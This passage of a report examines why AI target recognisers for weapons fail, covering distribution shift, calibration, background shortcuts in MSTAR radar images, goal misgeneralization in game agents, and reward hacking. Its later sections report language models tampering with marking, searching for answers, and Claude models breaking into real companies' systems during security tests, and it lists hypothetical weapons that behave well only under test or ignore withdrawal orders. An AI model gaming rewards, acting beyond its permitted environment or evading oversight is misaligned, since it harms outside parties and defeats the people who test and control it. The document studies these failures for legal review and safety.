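In Ukraine, the people being targeted are trying to cause distribution shift. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets", because the rest are still camouflaged. Matviyuk thinks automatic targeting suits large offensives with vehicles in the open. At Aero Center and the other Ukrainian drone companies the reporter spoke to, a human operator makes the final decision to strike.

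By June Russian crews were painting lorries with zebra stripes. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution". A person easily sees through the disguise, but engineers would have to retrain the recogniser on thousands of images of striped vehicles, and the Russians could then change the pattern. They may already be doing so, since one photographed lorry had black and white swirls. Russian airmen had earlier laid tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that the tyres made it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aeroplane.

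Not everyone agrees that camouflage works so well. CSIS, a Washington research institute, reports in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that recognition software counters decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, and that its range in combat has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre. Axe, a journalist who covers the war, describes drones that pick out vehicles in poor visibility. Paint designed for a daylight camera also does little to hide a hot engine from a thermal camera. These accounts are compatible with Matviyuk's if the software improves with each update and becomes less effective as the enemy adapts, and CSIS does add that the models need continuous data from the field.

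Most of these failures are misses. A drone that fails to recognise a striped lorry wastes a sortie but does not hit a civilian. False alarms matter more for distinction, and efforts to defeat camouflage could increase them, because a recogniser retrained to accept a wider range of shapes and colours as military may also accept more civilian vehicles. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy gave RFE/RL the example of a recogniser trained on military buses. Nobody would want it to identify school buses as military too.

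### Changes in the images, the mix and the labels

*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) distinguishes three kinds of distribution shift. In covariate shift, the images change, but the correct label for any given image stays the same. If x is an image and y is its correct label, such as "military" or "civilian", then P(x) changes and P(y | x) does not. The overhead missiles, the snow and the zebra stripes are mainly covariate shifts, because a striped army lorry is still an army lorry.

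In prior shift, each class looks the same as before but becomes more or less common, so P(y) changes while P(x | y) does not. Suppose a recogniser flags 95% of military vehicles (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 95% of civilian ones (its specificity). If engineers test it on 1,000 vehicles of each kind, it raises 950 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 95% of its alarms are correct.

The army then uses it on a road where one vehicle in twenty is military. Of the next 2,000 vehicles, the recogniser flags 95 of the 100 military ones and 95 of the 1,900 civilian ones, so only half the vehicles it flags are military. Its overall accuracy is still 95%, as in the test, and no image looks unusual.

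If π is the share of vehicles that are military, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the share of alarms that are real is sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)). An alarm multiplies the odds that the vehicle is military by s/(1 − c), which is 19 here. Odds of 1 to 1 become 19 to 1, and odds of 1 to 19 become even. If only one vehicle in 200 is military, about 9% of the alarms are real. For 95% of alarms to be real on the road where one vehicle in twenty is military, the recogniser would need a specificity of about 99.7%.

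Counting the traffic can correct for this kind of shift, and is easier than working out how snow affects a neural network. But the count goes out of date as civilians flee and later return, or when a successful campaign against military lorries leaves a larger share of civilian ones on the road. RFE/RL reports that the Ukrainian drones hunt on roads that both military and civilian vehicles use.

In concept shift, the correct label for the same image changes, so P(y | x) changes. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk missile struck a school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed at least 168 people. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Military Times reports that a wall went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, and sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that American planners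 had used outdated intelligence. The Decoder describes an ageing target database whose replacement is years behind schedule. Former officials blamed outdated data that people had entered, not a learned recogniser. A recogniser trained on old labels could make the same mistake, though, because a roof can look the same from above after the building becomes a school.

### A limit on the error, and why nobody can calculate it beforehand

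A reviewer would like to know how much worse a model can do in a new place. The standard theoretical answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a model h that sorts inputs into two classes, it is

e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

S is the source domain, where the training and test data came from. T is the "target domain", meaning the place of use rather than a military target. The left side is the model's error rate in T, and e_S(h) is its error rate in S. The divergence d measures how far apart the two sets of inputs are for models of the same family. Any two such models disagree with each other at some rate in S and at some rate in T, and d is twice the largest gap between those rates for any pair. λ is the lowest combined error in S and T that any single model in the family achieves.

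With invented numbers, a test error of 5%, a ½d of 10% and a λ of 4% would guarantee an error of at most 19% in use. A careful test can estimate the 5%. Estimating d requires images from the place of use, but they don't need labels. Ben-David and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell old images from new, because the more easily it succeeds, the further apart the two sets are. A reviewer working before deployment either has no such images or has reconnaissance pictures that the enemy can make obsolete by repainting its equipment. Estimating λ requires correct labels for images from the place of use, and those labels are what the recogniser is supposed to supply.

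The λ term matters even if the images match perfectly. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) warns that reducing the divergence to zero may still not be enough. At Minab, for example, satellite pictures of the compound might hardly have changed, so d would be close to zero, but a model that was right about the building's old use had to be wrong about its new one.

Having the images would not help much with a large neural network. Such a network could surely learn to separate oblique views from overhead ones, which puts ½ d close to its maximum of 1. The formula then permits an error rate of up to 100%, so any result, including Simpson's 75%, is consistent with it. The full theorem also adds an allowance for estimating d from a finite sample that grows with the flexibility of the model family. For a family with a VC dimension (the usual measure of flexibility) of one million, reducing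 the allowance to five percentage points would take hundreds of billions of images from each place.

The limit is so loose because it assumes almost nothing about how the two places are related. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* points out that a guarantee is impossible in general but becomes possible if one restricts how the domains may differ. Operating conditions are such restrictions. Enforcing "daylight, no snow, camera between 30 and 60 degrees above the horizon" removes much of the possible divergence, but not differences such as new paint.

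Ben-David and colleagues also worked out how to combine a few labelled examples from the new place with many from the old one, which is roughly what armies do when they update a recogniser with data from the front. These updates probably improve accuracy more than any theorem does, but they also replace the weights that the reviewer examined, perhaps every few weeks. A legal review that frequent would have to be little more than a fixed set of tests.

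### Calibration

It would help if a recogniser that cannot be accurate everywhere were less confident where it is less accurate. Calibration is the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated recogniser gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence, about 900 are correct. Researchers measure poor calibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If Simpson's program had an average confidence of 90% on the new data, where it was right 25% of the time, its expected calibration error was at least 65 percentage points.

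A network's confidence is less informative than it looks. The network computes a score z for each class it knows, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The share for class k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all the classes. "None of these" gets no share unless engineers add it as a class. A recogniser that knows only rocket launchers and lorries must therefore divide all its confidence between those two when the camera passes over a combine harvester.

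Modern image networks are usually overconfident, and the most common remedy is temperature scaling. Engineers divide all the scores by a number T, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out images. If two classes have scores 4 apart, softmax gives the leading one 98%. With T = 2, the gap shrinks to 2 and the confidence falls to 88%, but the leading class stays the same.

The correction is reliable only for images like those used to choose T. If a confidence of 88% was right for oblique views and accuracy on overhead views is 25%, the formula lowers the confidence only if the scores happen to move closer together. Prior shift spoils calibration even when the images themselves don't change. On the road with one military vehicle in twenty, alarms with a confidence of 95% are right half the time, although that confidence was exactly right in the test.

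Experiments support this. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an earlier finding that calibration gets worse under shift even where accuracy is partly maintained. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) notes that the standard calibration remedies for image classifiers all degrade under shift too. It also reports that networks for graph data, such as links between people, are often underconfident to begin with, so a reviewer cannot correct for the problem by subtracting a fixed amount from every stated confidence.

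Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest recent test on images, reported in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, including chest X-rays, eye scans and wildlife photographs, and measured calibration after realistic changes of scanner, place, population or prevalence. Starting from a large pretrained model and averaging the outputs of three models each helped substantially. For single models, the most effective step was to add unrelated photographs of textures when adjusting the confidence, about one for every ten ordinary images. Methods designed for shift were not necessarily better than this.

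Steps that improved calibration on shifted data tended to worsen it on data like the original. At least for temperature scaling, this is probably because one setting of T lowers confidence on familiar and unfamiliar images alike. A commander might accept a recogniser that is too cautious in ordinary conditions, but an operator who learns that it is nearly always right when it reports 60% confidence may start to ignore the number.

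*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) presents a method that consistently reduced calibration error under two simulated covariate shifts. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) addresses a problem closer to the reviewer's, which is how to keep confidence accurate under shifts the developers have not seen, without any data from the place of use. Progress on either problem would make confidence more useful as a warning, as would methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. At present, a confidence figure is good evidence only in conditions where somebody has checked it against the correct answers.

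### What a reviewer should have foreseen

A reviewer could easily have foreseen the change of angle in the Air Force test by asking from which angles the training images were taken and from which angle the new sensor would look. Simpson introduced the result with "What a surprise", apparently in irony. No reviewer could have predicted that accuracy would fall to 25% rather than 70%, but the law does not require that. It was enough to know that the old error rate no longer applied. A reviewer who knows this can demand a new test or exclude overhead views from the operating conditions.

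Snow raises a similar problem, though the responsibility may lie with someone else. A reviewer who assessed an early Maven model for use in Somalia had no reason to ask how it performed in snow, but whoever later approved such a model for Ukraine had good reason to ask.

Prior shift was also foreseeable, and reviewers have little excuse for missing it because the calculation takes only a minute. The review can require developers to report sensitivity and specificity separately, with a table showing what share of alarms would be false for different mixes of traffic. To use the table, the commander has to supply the mix. An army that gives its commanders only a single accuracy figure withholds information they need to judge the risk to civilians.

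Camouflage is harder. Any reviewer should expect an enemy to disguise vehicles, since navies painted ships in dazzle patterns in the First World War, but nobody could have listed zebra stripes, swirls and tyres in advance. The reviewer can have a separate team invent disguises and measure how the recogniser's errors change, especially whether they become false alarms. The results would cover only the disguises the team thought of, so for the others the reviewer has to rely on limits that don't depend on recognition, such as a small search area or an operator who looks at the picture before the strike.

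The duty to verify targets in Article 57 already addresses changes in what a label means. Buildings change hands and requisitioned lorries go back to their owners, so a reviewer can foresee that some labels will be wrong by the time of an attack, though not which ones. Tests on archived images will not reveal these errors if the archive carries the old labels. A reviewer could require every label for a fixed site to carry the date of its last check, and bar the weapon from striking any site whose check is too old.

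## The MSTAR radar images: recognising vehicles by their background

The Air Force recogniser failed when its developers gave it data from a different sensor. A recogniser can also pass its test for the wrong reason, because something other than the vehicle gives the answer away. This happens with MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a public American set of radar images. A network can identify most of its vehicles after somebody has blacked them out. (A popular story about a network that learned the weather instead of tanks is poorly documented. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that it probably never happened.)

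### How the ground became a clue

The Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory collected the images between 1995 and 1997 with synthetic aperture radar. An aircraft sends out radar pulses as it flies, and a computer combines the echoes into a picture. The method works at night and through cloud. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points, with a dark shadow behind it where the vehicle blocked the pulses. Radar engineers call the rest of the picture clutter, which here means the grainy echo of soil and plants.

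The usual test covers ten types of vehicle, including the T-72 tank, the BTR-70 troop carrier and the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun. Engineers train a network on 3,671 images taken with the radar pointing 17 degrees below the horizontal, and test it on 3,203 taken at 15 degrees. Networks now score about 99%. More than half of the studies in the field still rely on MSTAR, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025).

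The test images are less independent of the training images than the change of angle suggests. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux point out in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) that both sets show the same individual vehicles in the same places. The sites were all flat grassland, but the height, density and moisture of grass affect how strongly it reflects radar. If the BTR-70 stood on a brighter patch than the ZSU-23-4 in the training images, it did so in the test images too.

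Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, found that the ten types rank in exactly the same order by average ground brightness in both sets, and that the ground around the BTR-70 is more than two and a half times as bright as the ground around the ZSU-23-4. Some of this difference may come from the software that converts the radar data into pictures. It stretches brightness to a fixed range, so a vehicle with a very strong echo could make the grass around it look darker. Details of how the data were collected might settle the question, but they are not public.

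### Classification without the vehicle

Schumacher, Rosenbach and Schiller warned in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by exploiting the shared background clutter. In 2018 Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and it was right more than 40% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Belloni and colleagues later tested a trained network with 98% accuracy on images with parts removed. Its accuracy fell to 27% without the vehicle and to 33% without the clutter.

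That last figure is hard to interpret, because a network that has never seen a vehicle surrounded by black may fail for that reason alone. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, avoided this problem by training new networks on the altered images. Shaya blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 image, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and a network trained on these images still identified 73.3% of the vehicles. Shaya set the contrast using only the visible pixels, so a bright vehicle could not affect the frame's contrast. A long shadow might extend past a smaller mask, but accuracy was almost the same (74.9%) when only the central 64 by 64 pixels were blacked out.

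In the opposite experiment, a network given only a 64-pixel square around the vehicle scored 98.5%, compared with 99.1% for the whole image. A network can therefore get a high score from the vehicle alone, though it can also get a fairly good score without it.

These experiments show that the clue is available, but not how much an ordinary network relies on it. Li and colleagues estimated this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are three regions of the image: clutter C, target T (the vehicle) and shadow S. The researchers replace some regions with noise and record v, the network's score for the correct type. The clutter's value is its average contribution over every order in which the regions could be put back:

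φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(CT) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(CS) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(CTS) − v(TS)]

Suppose clutter adds 3 points by itself, 4 when the vehicle is already visible, 2 when the shadow is, and 3 when both are. Its value is then 3. If the three regions' values add up to 10, clutter accounts for 30% of the score.

Across eight networks, clutter, meaning the ground around the vehicle, made up between 27% and 50% of the total contribution to recognition. Li and colleagues call this reliance "non-causality", because the ground has no bearing on what the vehicle is. ConvNeXt-Tiny had the largest clutter share and also the highest test accuracy, at 98.2%. When the researchers randomised the brightness of the ground relative to the vehicle, the clutter's share fell from 36% to 7% in a small network but only from 50% to 45% in ConvNeXt-Tiny. They conclude that large networks learn the ground's texture as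 well as its brightness.

### Newer radar images

Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology built the ATRNet-STAR dataset to replace MSTAR. They used a drone-mounted radar to image 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings: a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. The best network they tried scored 96.4% when they split the images randomly into training and test sets. When they trained ten networks on the two open settings and tested them in the other three, the networks scored between 13% and 34%.

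Shaya repeated the masking experiments on these images:

| Test | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Only a square around the vehicle | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same settings | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new settings | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

Using images from five settings did not stop the network from recognising vehicles by the ground around them. A random split puts almost identical views of the same parked vehicle into both the training and test sets, so the ground in the test images also appears in the training images. In new settings, relying on the ground caused errors, and hiding it raised accuracy by eight percentage points.

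But hiding the ground recovered only a small part of the loss. The network given only the square around the vehicle scored 94.7% in the settings it was trained on and 30.8% elsewhere. Liu and colleagues note that buildings and trees can hide part of a vehicle or add their own echoes, which changes the vehicle's appearance as well as its surroundings. Shaya's square measured 80 pixels a side and the typical box around a vehicle measured 45, so more than two thirds of the network's input still lay outside the box. The experiment therefore cannot determine exactly how much of the drop the shortcut caused.

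### Equal scores and different behaviour

Testing on held-out images from the same collection cannot reveal a shortcut that works throughout the collection. If one recogniser uses the vehicle and another uses a mixture of vehicle and grass, they will agree on nearly every MSTAR image. Their scores can differ by no more than the share of test images on which they disagree, so the scores will be nearly equal.

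D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the general problem. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Which of these models it returns is more or less arbitrary. In other cases, a model needs the misleading clue to get the best score. Doctors often draw in ink around skin lesions that they think are cancerous, for example, and a network that ignored the ink might score lower on such photographs. On MSTAR, the network that saw little besides the vehicle came within 0.6 points of the one that saw everything, so a model can score nearly as well with little of the background, but nothing in the usual training procedure selects such a model.

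Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*, show that models with nearly equal scores on the ordinary test can perform very differently on new backgrounds. They cut the vehicles and their shadows out of the MSTAR test images and put them on ground that the same radar had recorded elsewhere. Two of their networks, A-ConvNet and MobileNetV2, scored 97.9% and 98.0% on the ordinary test, but about 50% and 33% on the new ground.

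Training on more radar images does not necessarily make a model rely less on the background. SARATR-X, a large model first trained on about 180,000 radar images of many kinds, matched the ordinary network's 99.1% on MSTAR in Shaya's tests. With the vehicle removed, it scored 79.2%, about six points more than the ordinary network. It apparently learned more from the ground, a difference that could not be seen in the standard score.

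D'Amour and colleagues found that models could behave differently even when their training differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The seed made little difference in Shaya's new settings, where three runs of the same network varied by about a point. The network's design and training method probably matter more here. Either way, a developer who replaces or retrains a recogniser after its legal review cannot rely on an unchanged test score to show that the review still holds.

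### Checks and their limits

Swapping the background is the easiest direct test of a finished network. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation*, swapped in patches of roads, trees, buildings and fields, using separate patches for training and testing. Networks trained on the original images scored between 50% and 60%, and training on varied backgrounds raised this to above 90%. Peng and colleagues used a related method, which trains the network to respond the same way to a vehicle whatever surrounds it. Their six networks then lost less than five points on unfamiliar backgrounds, and their ordinary scores barely changed.

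These encouraging results suggest that developers can weaken this shortcut with little downside once they know about it. But all the replacement ground came from the MSTAR programme's own radar, and pasted backgrounds miss some effects of a real wood, where branches hide parts of the vehicle. Replacing the background can also distort the result. All six of Peng's original networks lost more accuracy on a blank background than on real ground, so a tester who used only blank backgrounds would have overestimated the effect of moving to a new place.

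Removing the surroundings does not remove every misleading clue. Geng and colleagues trained a network that scored 97.2% on the ready-made MSTAR image files. When they made new test images from the raw radar data with balanced contrast, the same network scored 65.3%. It had probably learned differences in brightness that depended partly on how the files had been prepared.

Testing at new sites is more realistic because the ground, the obstacles and the vehicle's appearance all change together. For the same reason, a low score does not show which change caused it, and a high score is evidence only for similar sites. Such testing is also slow. ATRNet-STAR took nearly two years, even with civilian vehicles that the researchers could place where they liked, which an army can seldom do with an enemy's newest launcher.

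Attribution maps colour each part of an image by its estimated influence on the network's answer. In 2018 Heiligers and Huizing used a common method, Grad-CAM, on a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten MSTAR types. Such a map can reveal a clue that nobody had suspected, but the methods disagree. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) compares six of them on one radar network. In some images Grad-CAM highlighted the background, while two other methods highlighted the target. The paper treats the maps centred on the target as more accurate. That is risky, because if the network does use the ground, the map that highlights the ground is the correct one. A reviewer should follow up a suspicious map by testing the network on images with swapped backgrounds, and should not take a reassuring map as proof that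 the network relies on the target.

Even a thorough check for reliance on the background can miss other shortcuts. In another of Shaya's experiments, all 40 vehicle types had training images taken at 15 degrees, but only 30 types also had images taken at 60 degrees. When Shaya tested the other ten types at 60 degrees, the network was right 9% of the time and assigned about 90% of their images to one of the 30 types. Accuracy was higher, at 22%, when no type had training images at 60 degrees. The network had apparently learned to treat the steep view as a sign that the vehicle was one of the 30. An army could create the same problem by training a system on many steep views of enemy launchers and few of civilian lorries. Because the viewing angle is known, Shaya suggests that the system refer an image to a human analyst if it lacks training images of a candidate type from a similar angle.

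### What developers could have known

None of these studies tested a fielded weapon. Suppose a developer trained a munition's recogniser on MSTAR and reported 99% accuracy, and the munition later struck a tractor because of the field it stood in. The developer could hardly call this kind of failure unforeseeable, because specialists had published the warning by 2005. Schumacher also co-wrote *Ground Target Automatic Recognition by Radar* (Kempf, Vignaud and colleagues, 2008), the final report of a NATO group with specialists from more than ten countries and organisations. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020), a survey of the field, lists the correlated backgrounds among the dataset's major flaws.

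Shaya's background-only and vehicle-only tests also need only two extra training runs, and a legal reviewer can ask for the results without understanding the network. The same is true for secret military datasets. Nobody can say in advance which clues a new dataset contains, but engineers generally know that the surroundings may be one of them.

The commander is in a different position under the Galić standard, because commanders do not read radar journals. If the weapon's file lists only "99%", a commander may reasonably believe it, and whoever left out the background test is at fault.

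A developer who had swapped backgrounds, tested at new sites and still missed the viewing-angle clue would have a much better defence. It would be weaker for anyone who builds a recogniser after November 2026, when Shaya published the result.

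## Game experiments in which trained agents pursued the wrong goal

The networks trained on MSTAR only had to name the vehicle in a picture. A system that chooses a series of actions, such as a drone that steers itself, can also fail by applying the skills it learned in training to the wrong goal. The clearest evidence comes from video games, where researchers can move one object and watch what happens. More recent evidence comes from general-purpose AI models, some of which broke into real companies' computers during tests. None of these systems was a weapon, so how far the results apply to a particular weapon depends on how it works.

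### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched the task. The coin was at the far right of every training level, next to a wall.

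The researchers then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still handled the obstacles and monsters well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward during training as getting the coin.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 new levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that ignored the coin and only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. The gap is too large to be chance. Armstrong and colleagues think it probably comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards, and they show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that making the coin invisible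 hardly changed their agent's score.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the end wall or just moving right. When they made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. The training method also produces a "critic", a part of the system that estimates future reward, and its estimates were highest just before the wall. The critic and the part that chooses the agent's moves had therefore learned different wrong goals. An engineer who inspected only the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

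To distinguish a wrong goal from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues ask whether an agent's path τ is more probable if the agent was pursuing some goal or if it was following an arbitrary rule that serves no goal. They diagnose goal misgeneralization if the reward is low and the goal explanation makes the path more probable (p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)). They tested this on artificial paths across a small grid. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position were millions of times more probable if the agent was pursuing a goal. For paths that mostly wandered, the method gave only a 7% probability that the agent was pursuing one. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so a weapons reviewer could not simply run it on a drone.

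### How much variety is enough

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and that doing so in more levels helped further. In Shah and colleagues' version, the agent learned to go for coins anywhere in the level after training in which the coin's position varied only within the last 20% of each level.

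The same remedy worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within larger and larger regions around the corner. Performance improved, but the agents kept using location as a clue until the region was quite large. The CoinRun result could not have been used to predict how much variety the maze would need, so a developer who reports having varied the target's position has not shown that the variation was enough.

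Armstrong and colleagues tested a different remedy, a proprietary algorithm from Armstrong's company. It compared images from 50 new levels with the training data and produced two candidate goals, roughly "reach the right-hand end" and "reach the coin". A person looked at one picture for each goal and chose the coin. After further training on that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, while a version that pursued both goals without human input got it in 65.42%. Asking a person to choose between candidate goals is promising for weapons too, but this method needs images from the new environment, and the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins.

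### A partner that leads the wrong way

Shah and colleagues describe a worse case than a missed coin, involving an agent that other researchers had trained to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. The agent received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one, and the order changed from game to game. During training, a partner program often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow the partner.

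When the partner instead visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it and collected repeated penalties. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to change course. It did far worse than a program moving at random. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a better outcome than competently following the partner in the wrong order.

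Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization. These experiments show that it can happen but are poor evidence of how often it would happen in a system that engineers had tried to make robust.

### The boat that circled for points

A failure in another game, CoastRunners, looks similar but has a different cause. Most people understand the aim of this boat race as finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that an agent OpenAI trained on the score found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

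The mistake was in the points for targets, which are a shaping reward, meaning a reward for steps towards the real goal. DeepMind (2020) explained that shaping rewards can change which behaviour scores best unless they are "potential-based". Engineers make them potential-based by giving every position s a value Φ(s), such as the distance covered along the course, and rewarding a move from s to s′ with γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). If γ is 1, these rewards add up to zero around any closed loop, so an agent would gain nothing from circling as it did in CoastRunners, where every circle added points.

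An investigator can often tell the two failures apart from the agent's score when it went wrong. The boat scored very well, which is typical of specification gaming. The agent that ran past the coin scored badly by the standard its engineers had used to train it, which suggests goal misgeneralization.

The remedies differ as well. More training with the same reward would only have made the boat better at circling, so its engineers had to change the reward. The CoinRun reward was already correct, so the agent needed training on more varied levels.

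### Reward exploitation in 2025 and 2026

Specification gaming, which many researchers now call reward hacking, is common in the most capable language models. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can mark, such as writing code that passes tests. The model can sometimes pass by looking up the answer or tampering with the marking.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how the evaluation organisation looked for reward hacking in OpenAI's o3. Its staff first inspected runs with unusually high scores and found reward hacking in three groups of tasks. They then read every run in those groups and found many more attempts, most of which had not raised the score. A developer who investigates only suspiciously good results will therefore miss the failed attempts, which are also evidence of what the model tends to do.

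Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested models in eight settings, five of which did not involve coding. In one, the task file was empty, and the model could score by inventing an answer. Every leading model they tested exploited such flaws in most of the settings. They also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of exploitation rose by 32% to 170% after this training, and the increase was much larger on coding tasks, which resemble much of the training. Telling a model not to exploit a particular flaw reduced the rate substantially but not to zero.

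Rates of reward hacking vary so much between tests that a low rate on one is weak evidence about other tasks. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured rates from 0% to 13.9%, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at zero. METR found that Opus 4.5's successor, Opus 4.6, tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at another set of tasks, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero's (2026) survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the British government's AI Security Institute reports that every model it checked sometimes broke the rules of its security tests, and that more capable models did not do so consistently more or less often. The institute names military decision-making as an area where such behaviour could have very serious consequences.

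*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, November 2026) reports an experiment that links the boat and coin experiments. Gui gave coding models hard, unfamiliar problems in an environment that could not leak the answers. Nearly every model searched for them anyway, first in the project's history and then across the file system. Gui argues that the models had learned this habit in training environments that did leak answers. If so, a faulty reward taught the behaviour, and the models continued it where it earned no reward. Correcting the reward in the final test would then not remove the habit.

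### The models that broke into real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and published a longer assessment. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional company's computer. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

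In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

Anthropic at first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Its later experiments weakened that explanation. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of its steps.

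The researchers also replayed the moment before the model committed to the upload and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its permitted environment about 45% of the time, with or without the added signs. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped the model in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the next step, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

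Anthropic attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of the task. It found no single cause in training, and biased reasoning did not become more common as reinforcement learning went on, so neither specification gaming nor goal misgeneralization is an established diagnosis. In an error that a military lawyer would recognise, Claude Opus 4.7 realised that the company it was attacking was real but treated it as a permitted target because it had the same name as the fictional one and was reachable from the exercise network.

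The false statement about internet access matters for weapons because their operating conditions are also statements about the world that can be false. A system that behaves acceptably while those conditions hold may behave very differently if, for example, somebody connects software meant for exercises to a live launcher.

### From game agents to weapons

Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, apply these ideas to weapons. Their white paper responds to an earlier draft of the UN expert group's rolling text and argues that the draft relies too heavily on testing. It sets out nine risks, most of them illustrated with short scenarios. The scenarios are imagined, and they assume very different kinds of machine:

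| Colijn and Podar's example | What the failure requires | Possible in a plain target recogniser? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls as uniforms change | A trained model and a changed battlefield | Yes |
| A drone tracks aid convoys as "suspicious" | A recognition error, or a learned controller with the wrong goal | Only the recognition error |
| A weapon told to reduce detected gunfire attacks building sites and fireworks | Training or planning that selects actions by their effect on a score | No |
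| A weapon comes to prefer bridges and power plants | Learning in the field and a free choice of targets | No |
| A surveillance system behaves well only while under test | A system that can tell tests from real use and act on the difference | No |
| A unit ignores an order to withdraw | A system that can plan, and can disregard or block the order | No |

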